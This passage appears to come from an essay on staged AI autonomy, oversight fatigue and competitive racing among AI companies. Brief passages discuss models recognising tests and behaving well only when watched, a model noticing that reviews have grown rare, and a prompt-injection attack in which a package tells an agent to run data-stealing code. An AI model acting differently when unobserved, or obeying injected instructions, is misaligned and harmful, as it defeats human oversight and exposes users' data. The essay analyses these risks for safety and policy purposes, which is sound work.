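Staged release is a compromise between tools and agents. People approve every action at first and loosen control as the system builds a track record.

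In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot that gives a medical AI system autonomy in stages. The system, from the company Nolla Health, prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

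The stages relax only the approval step. At every stage, the AI must choose from treatments that people have approved in advance, and it can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. A patient who gets the wrong cream can usually stop using it, so this is one of the safest places in medicine to start.

An earlier Utah pilot, which lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, has been more contentious. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10 per cent of later ones. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who go without one might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

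The board members wanted the state to suspend the pilot immediately, and the state refused. Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. That is a good answer for the first stage but not for the later ones, which were the reason to run the pilot. The state requires "consistent safety" before the AI moves to the next stage, but its letter doesn't specify how many errors would be too many. The state can still change or cancel the pilot, and the AI must hand complicated cases to a physician.

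A state may also lack the authority to grant this autonomy. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that the acne system might count as a medical device that needs federal review.

Driverless cars have a much longer record. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the taxi company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. On 11 November, California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city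 streets.

California withdrew the cars' autonomy only in the setting where they had gone wrong. Regulators could do this because Waymo can change how every car in its fleet operates. A developer has the same control over a model that runs on its own computers, but not over one that anyone can download.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent, because a clean record would be surprising if the true rate were any higher. Solving

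(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column of the table shows how often a system that fails once in 1,000 cases would produce a record this clean.

| Cases without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 failure rate would go unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
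| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

If the first stage of the acne pilot had no failures, that would therefore still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. After 500 patients without a failure, that upper bound would fall to 0.6 per cent. The true rate could be far lower, but if the AI went on to treat 50,000 people, a rate of 0.6 per cent would mean 300 failures.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a failure. Nolla Health says that clinicians agree with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations, so reviewers might disagree with three or four of the first 100. Some of those disagreements will be matters of preference, and others may be errors. If people who want the pilot to continue decide which are which, they may count too few as errors.

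If reviewers notice only a fraction d of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes roughly 3/(n × d). A physician who catches half of the AI's errors and finds none in 500 cases has shown only that the failure rate is probably below 1.2 per cent.

Checking only a sample makes failures slower to find. Suppose one prescription in 1,000 is harmful and physicians review 10 per cent of all prescriptions, as in the renewal pilot. On average, the AI will issue 10,000 prescriptions, ten of them harmful, for each harmful one that a physician reviews.

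None of this is a serious objection to the acne pilot, where most errors are minor and a failure rate below 1 per cent may be acceptable. But to show with the same confidence that a catastrophe happens less than once in a million uses, people would need three million uses without one, and they would risk a catastrophe each time.

Even Waymo's record is short by this standard. Injury crashes are common enough for an informative comparison with human drivers, but deaths are much rarer. If nobody had died in any crash during the 270 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would still be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, close to the average for all American traffic.

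The rule of three also applies only to similar cases. Millions of ordinary miles show little about what a car will do when police are blocking the road. The cases must be independent as well, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so one fault can cause many failures at once. This is why several of them made the same mistake at the same closure, where human drivers would probably have made different decisions.

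Replacing the model also changes the conditions. If Nolla Health replaced its model after 400 patients, the first 400 results would be weak evidence about the remaining ones. This becomes a serious problem if progress accelerates. In the accelerating version of the ten-step example, seven new models appear in the final 12 months. A one-year trial of almost any of them would end after the company had replaced it.

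The method could fail entirely if a system behaves differently when people are checking. A model that behaves well only because a person approves each action will have a perfect record in the first stage, but that record won't show how it will behave in the next. There is no reason to suspect this of an acne prescriber, but some of Claude's test scores already have this weakness because Claude can often recognise a test. Random checks help somewhat, since a model that can't tell which of its actions a person will review can't misbehave only in the others. It may still be able to tell that reviews have become rare, though.

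For these reasons, a clean record is a good basis for letting a system do more of the same work, but not for letting it do something new. Even a long, clean record of answering emails is a poor reason to give an agent access to a bank account.

### How much autonomy people give AI agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the best data, drawn from people's use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. New users let the agent work without approving any of its actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40 per cent.

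The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the threshold for the longest one in a thousand nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that people were giving the agent more freedom partly out of habit and trust. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they get in practice. That supports the hopeful argument, since it means people are holding some autonomy back, but they seem to hold back less as they gain experience.

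Anthropic also looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, and 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000 actions, looked irreversible. Claude made these classifications itself, and Anthropic couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a simulation.

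Humans were involved in 87 per cent of actions on very simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people tend to supervise complex tasks less closely, even though mistakes in them are harder to spot.

Experienced users still pay attention to what the agent does. They interrupted Claude Code in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users, and Anthropic thinks they have switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in. But their reasons for interrupting were mostly practical. In 32 per cent of cases the user wanted to add missing information or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures don't show how often a user prevented real damage.

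### Whether approval stays meaningful

Feng and colleagues left open how designers can stop people at level 4, where a person approves only the risky actions, from losing interest and approving everything. Figures Anthropic published in August 2026 suggest that most coding agents haven't solved this problem. Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. Many of those requests were harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

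Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request for permission showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

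The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, so people protecting their own files might do better. But lower stakes don't easily explain the decline within a session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. If a reviewer catches 13.6 per cent of failures, then finding no failures in 500 reviewed cases puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 4.4 per cent instead of 0.6.

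People do pay attention to some decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. Plans come up less often and are easier to judge. A developer who wants human approval to be an effective check should probably ask for it rarely, at points where the person can understand what is at stake.

To solve this, Anthropic handed most of the approvals to another AI system. In "auto mode", a separate classifier reads each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several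 plans on 14 August. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

People are giving agents more autonomy, and on this evidence supervision has improved too. The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but notes that it would still have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to favour the result, because business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25 per cent more pieces of finished code.

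The most impressive result concerns prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or file that it reads. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 such attacks ten times each against Claude models using auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. By the rule of three, this puts the success rate below about 4 per cent if each of the 72 attacks counts as one independent case. Counting all 720 attempts would lower the bound to about 0.4 per cent, but repeats of the same attack are not independent. Either bound covers only attacks like those in the test, which the evaluators had tuned against an older model. A determined attacker would tune new ones against the current model and its classifier.

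Willison would like more independent confirmation. He describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop, in which a seemingly ordinary software package contains instructions for the agent to run a second package that steals data. He also reports that, according to an Anthropic employee, almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. One of the companies most concerned about safety therefore already routinely lets agents work on AI research with little human approval, which may be the most consequential kind of autonomy.

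Willison's plan is to run agents where they can't reach any data or tools they could use to do harm. This doesn't depend on a person staying alert through fifty requests, and it works whether or not the model can detect that it is being monitored. But it also rules out much of the work that companies most want agents to do, and a company that adopted it would have to forgo that work even if its rivals allowed it.

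## Whether competition erodes restraint

A company that slows down may lose customers, researchers and investors to rivals that don't, but it keeps its place in the market if they slow down too. Restraint is supposed to allow more time for safeguards, and competition could eliminate almost all of that extra time even if every company would rather go slower.

### Two companies and one market

Suppose companies A and B are competing for a market worth $100 billion. Each can wait until its safeguards are ready, or hurry without them. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one hurries, it gets $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. Each company that hurries adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which would cost each company $100 billion, whoever caused it. All these figures are invented. Subtracting the expected loss gives the following payoffs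 in billions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B waits | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| A hurries | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |

If B waits, A gets 70 by hurrying and 50 by waiting. If B hurries, A gets 30 by hurrying and 10 by waiting. A therefore does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both hurry, they get 30 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

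A wins $30 billion more of the market by hurrying, but adds $10 billion to its own expected loss. If the disaster would cost each company $300 billion, the added loss would cancel the gain, and at any higher figure A would do better to wait. The next table gives A's payoff when the disaster costs each company $400 billion. Its last column also assumes that one company hurrying creates the full 20 per cent risk and a second adds nothing.

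| | Each hurrying company adds 10 points of risk | One hurrying company creates all the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 50 | 50 |
| Only A hurries | 40 | 0 |
| Only B hurries | −20 | −60 |
| Both hurry | −30 | −30 |

When each company adds its own risk, A should now wait whatever B does. When one company is enough to create all the risk, A should wait if B waits. But if B hurries, A should hurry too, however terrible the disaster, because A would face the same risk either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the race to AGI works like the second case, and that the shared catastrophe cancels out of each player's decision. In the example, it cancels out only if A expects B to hurry. If A trusts B to wait, the size of the disaster is a strong reason for A to wait too.

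Liability can work where a shared loss doesn't, because only the companies that hurried have to pay. Suppose a court would make them split the damages equally. If B is already hurrying, A would still win $30 billion more of the market by joining in, but it would face a 20 per cent chance of paying half the damages. Waiting would be better for A if total damages exceeded $300 billion. However, each company would have to be able to pay more than $150 billion. A company that would go bankrupt well below that amount has little reason to fear damages beyond what it can pay.

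People who disagree about whether AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma often disagree about the size of the rewards and risks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a competitor's own interest, because people overestimate the prize and underestimate the risks, and because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Real companies can also skip some precautions and keep others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for any number of teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

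A weaker team can therefore win by taking more risk. A team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.7 scores 0.2. A rival with a capability of 0.6 can beat it by cutting safety to 0.2, which gives a score of 0.4. The chance of disaster then rises from 30 to 80 per cent.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

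Armstrong and colleagues then look for an equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The simplest case is when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the cost balance when

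se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's choice depends on Δ, its margin over the runner-up. It chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, which is the highest safety level at which the runner-up gains nothing by choosing a lower one. These formulas give the following chances of disaster.

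| Teams | Enmity | μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A higher μ makes disaster less likely, because skill then decides more of the race and skipping precautions helps less. More enmity makes disaster more likely. Adding teams usually does too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams skip precautions and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

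In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind.

The percentages aren't estimates of real danger, and they depend on some strong assumptions. In the model, only the first AI counts, so coming second is worth nothing in itself. Every precaution slows a team down, so a team can always improve its chances of winning by dropping one. Each team also chooses only once and can't respond to the others. An enmity of 1 seems too high for most companies, since a company that comes second in the AI market can still make a lot of money, and its staff would prefer that to a catastrophe.

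### Rivals who can respond to each other

Economists have recently relaxed some of these assumptions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm passes a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. When the danger is low, the only equilibrium of the main type studied is for both firms to race. When the danger is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen.

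This is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, because self-interested firms can restrain themselves without a government when the danger is greatest. But they have to agree that the danger is great, and the forecasters in the 2022 tournament couldn't agree about that after four months of discussion.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities, since a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues find the opposite, that information about rivals makes things worse. The findings differ mostly because of whether firms can respond to each other. In a single choice, knowing a rival's strength only helps a team decide how much to gamble. Over a longer contest, a firm that can see its rival slow down can safely slow down too. Real AI companies respond to one another, but they use their best models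 internally for months before anyone else sees them.

Restraint also depends on whether competitors trust each other. When an interviewer asked Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, he replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which studies firms that would each stop if the other did. If each firm suspects strongly enough that its rival will never stop, both race until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can do harm at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for that proof before stopping itself.

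Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the haste in AI development comes from rivalry. In the model, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which takeoff takes racing companies 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the companies all followed a single rule that served their joint interest, takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 per cent.

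Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, which is about 1.39 when the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the hazard by 0.083. Companies are impatient and each bears only part of the danger it creates, but these factors alone would lead them to refuse a month's delay only if it reduced the hazard by less than 0.0075. The desire to beat the others has to explain the rest of the gap. However, the model can't show that rivalry is strong enough to cause such a race, because Gan set its strength to make the companies race at the assumed speed.

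Gan finds that if only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule. But if all companies published their discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the joint pace. This gives some support to LeCun, who is reassured by how quickly breakthroughs spread, but in practice companies publish late and keep a lot secret.

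There is a little evidence about how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play in pairs, choosing each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they didn't. In later analysis, the researchers found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe move when their opponent had just done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. The researchers hadn't predicted these patterns, so they need confirming. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

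### What companies promise

Frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the safeguards each would require. Companies revise these frameworks often, so anyone can check whether the promises weaken as competition increases.

Anthropic's framework has changed the most. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures couldn't keep up. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that making commitments alone didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

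Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in particular competitive situations once it has, or will soon have, what it calls a "highly capable" model.

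| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
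| A competitor is close and has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover |

A promise to wait would do the most harm in the last situation, where B hurries. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It added that this situation had "not yet arisen", so it loosened its promise in anticipation.

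The argument is stronger if one careless company is enough to create all the risk than if every company that hurries adds its own. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents happened separately and to different victims, which suggests that each company adds its own risk.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders consider the change a broken commitment, and that some no longer trust any safety promises from AI companies. If rivals share that distrust, it could make racing more likely.

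OpenAI added its escape clause earlier, in April 2025, writing that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

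Google DeepMind made a similar argument about security in February 2025, calling it a "collective-action problem" because one developer's protections are worth much less to society if others don't adopt them. The company has since published two more versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version, considers it an improvement overall but says it still depends on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

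The three companies' positions therefore resemble one another more than they did in 2023. Promises that depend on what rivals do could still restrain the whole industry if every company is willing to match the others, but someone has to be able to check whether they do. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks "have weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clarity about who makes the decisions.

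### What companies do

Companies have sometimes held models back. In 2019 OpenAI waited nine months before releasing the largest version of its GPT-2 model because it worried about misuse. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and didn't release it, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, the race began anyway, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

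The most disruptive recent example of restraint followed the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release, kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and stopped many other research jobs until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability and so needed stronger safeguards.

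Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing power needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. In Gan's model, where quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its pace, that would slow research by roughly a tenth. So OpenAI accepted a disadvantage that its rivals didn't have to. But it did so after a public failure, when carrying on as before would also have hurt it.

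Some evidence also points to haste. In 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In June 2026, OpenAI staff let the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack continue after an alert. Competition may not explain that decision, since people in companies without rivals also ignore alarms. Even when OpenAI described its pauses in August, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need to advance and "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

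A month earlier, Pachocki had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. It warns that AI could soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. It says that society may need to buy time, but that companies and countries all face "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown.

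The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, so this is good evidence that people who could slow a company down feel unable to do it alone. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." Most of the signatories don't run companies, and they are asking a government for the means to restrain their own employers, so they are probably not making excuses for them, though competitive pressure is a convenient explanation for people who want to keep going. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

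### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can also improve safety. He describes a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces push others to copy it. His main example is recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few people have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects with customers and the media.

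Safety frameworks spread among frontier AI companies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by May 2024 Google DeepMind had become the third company to have one. Governments were also asking for such documents, so imitation probably explains only part of the spread. Loosening the frameworks later spread too. OpenAI added its clause about rivals in 2025, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in 2026.

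Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad bargain. Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and in his view it draws its rivals into both races. That might be worthwhile if the resulting standards were high enough, but he considers Anthropic's own "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. He also points out that, as Amodei concedes, a company can set an example from second place. The recruitment argument is weak too, since candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise its practices whether or not they care about them.

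A race to the top should work best for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a test or adopting a better filter. Consistent with this, Anthropic says in its appendix that it will try to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar or lower, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so. Waiting six months is a large sacrifice because rivals may not do the same, so a race to the top is least likely to produce the kind of restraint that R measures.

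### Customers, courts and reputation

Customers give companies another reason to be careful. A bank won't pay for an agent that sometimes deletes its records, however clever the agent is. Work on reliability can therefore put a company ahead of its competitors, so not every precaution seems to slow it down. For example, the safety classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks more dangerous commands than the human testers did and lets business customers finish more work.

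But customers mostly pay for protection against harm to themselves and have less reason to pay to protect strangers. They also can't test whether a model is hiding its intentions. Many switch off safeguards that get in their way, as they do in a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions. When a company uses a model internally to build the next one, there is no outside customer.

A damaged reputation can hurt a careless company if people find out in time. In the model used by *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share the market in proportion to their speed, but a team that skips precautions may be found out and lose everything. Suppose skipping precautions doubles a team's speed. Against a careful rival, it would get two-thirds of the market instead of half if it were not found out. If the chance of exposure is above a quarter, its expected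 share falls below half, so it would do better to take precautions. The threat is much weaker if exposure is likely to come only after the race.

Liability adds a direct cost. Amodei wants companies to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and he opposes any law that would weaken that liability. But he thinks liability isn't enough without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees, because a company's incentives still don't match the danger to everyone else. Liability should work well for harms like a broken database or a hacked company, where a court can identify who is responsible and they can pay, but it works worst for a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to sue.

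### Asilomar and human cloning

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves even though being first brought great rewards. In 1974 leading biologists asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The US government issued detailed rules in 1976 and later relaxed them as the experiments proved safer than feared.

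This largely fits the hopeful argument. Researchers saw a possible danger early, stopped, prepared safeguards and then went ahead in stages. But the pause on most of the work lasted less than a year, and the biologists' situation made restraint easier. Most of them depended on public grants, so funding agencies could enforce the rules by withholding money. The biotechnology industry hardly existed, and no company stood to lose billions by waiting. The restraint also did not bind governments working in secret, and the Soviet Union went on to use the new methods in its biological weapons programme.

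Human cloning is an example of much longer restraint. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Many countries have since banned cloning people, and almost thirty years later there is still no confirmed case. This is good evidence that a technology doesn't become inevitable as soon as it looks possible.

However, human cloning offers little to a competitor. Attempts in animals often fail or produce sick offspring, the public finds the idea repellent, and a country that cloned a brilliant scientist would have to wait decades for any benefit. A better AI model can earn money within days and help build its successor within weeks. Strong norms against cloning also did not stop one determined scientist from breaking a closely related norm against gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create the first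 gene-edited babies, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. His experiment affected a few children and gave other scientists little reason to copy him, but a company that abandons shared restraint and releases a more capable AI model gives every rival a reason to follow.

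## How much time each way of slowing down would buy

AI companies can slow down by waiting before using a new model in their research, using less computing power for that research, holding a model back until they can show it is safe, starting a training run late, or stopping altogether. Estimates of the time gained range from two days to a year or more, and the length of the delay a company announces is a poor guide to the actual gain.

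### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's promises

In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators continuing access to its work. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whatever its rivals did.

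In November, Amodei outlined a US law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

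The law would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement by imposing a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and a qualified agency could make the period much longer. Amodei wants to draw a line somewhere between AI that writes code for filtering data, which companies have used for years, and AI that builds its own successors without anyone understanding how.

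Anthropic's own steps are smaller. When a model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of data.) The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. No security incident prompted the delay, and Amodei says Anthropic will extend it if necessary.

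In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days almost laughably short and objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer period unless its competitors do too. Amodei considers even six weeks very substantial, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a delay can use up much of a company's lead and still gain the world very little time.

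### Waiting periods

During a waiting period, people continue their research with the previous model, so the company loses only the extra speed the new one would have given it.

In the accelerating version of the ten-step example, each step takes 80 per cent as long as the one before. A company that has to use the previous model therefore works at 80 per cent of the speed it could have reached, so a wait of two and a half months sets it back by

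2.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.5 months.

The company loses about that much again with each new model. The table extends the calculation to other waiting periods.

| Waiting period | Step five arrives in month | Step ten arrives in month | Delay to step ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 26.8 | – |
| 14 days | 20.5 | 27.6 | 25 days |
| 2.5 months | 22.2 | 30.9 | 4.1 months |
| 9 months | 25.8 | 38.3 | 11.5 months |

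Häggström reached a higher figure for the 14-day wait, 84 days, by assuming that six more generations of Claude, and so six waits, separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return. But he also assumed, as he acknowledged, that no progress happens during the waits. In the ten-step example, nine waits total 126 days but delay the last step by only 25.

Lifland estimates the delays with the AI Futures Project's full model of takeoff. A 60 to 90 day wait would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher, and with it the full automation of AI research, by about two months. It would delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could do nearly all white-collar work, by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four weeks. As in the ten-step example, the delay grows as more models pass through the wait.

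These figures are medians from very wide distributions, and the assumptions behind them are favourable. Lifland assumes that the 60 to 90 day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, an assumption he calls generous. He also assumes that the 14-day wait stays in place throughout takeoff, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Amodei's proposed rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could improve its models in many small steps and argue that none counted.

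A company could also get around the rule in other ways. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that it could run the restricted model on computers the auditors don't know about. It could also release the model to customers, let an outside firm do AI research with it and quietly bring the results back in. Or it could use a competitor's newest public model, which the company's own waiting period might not cover.

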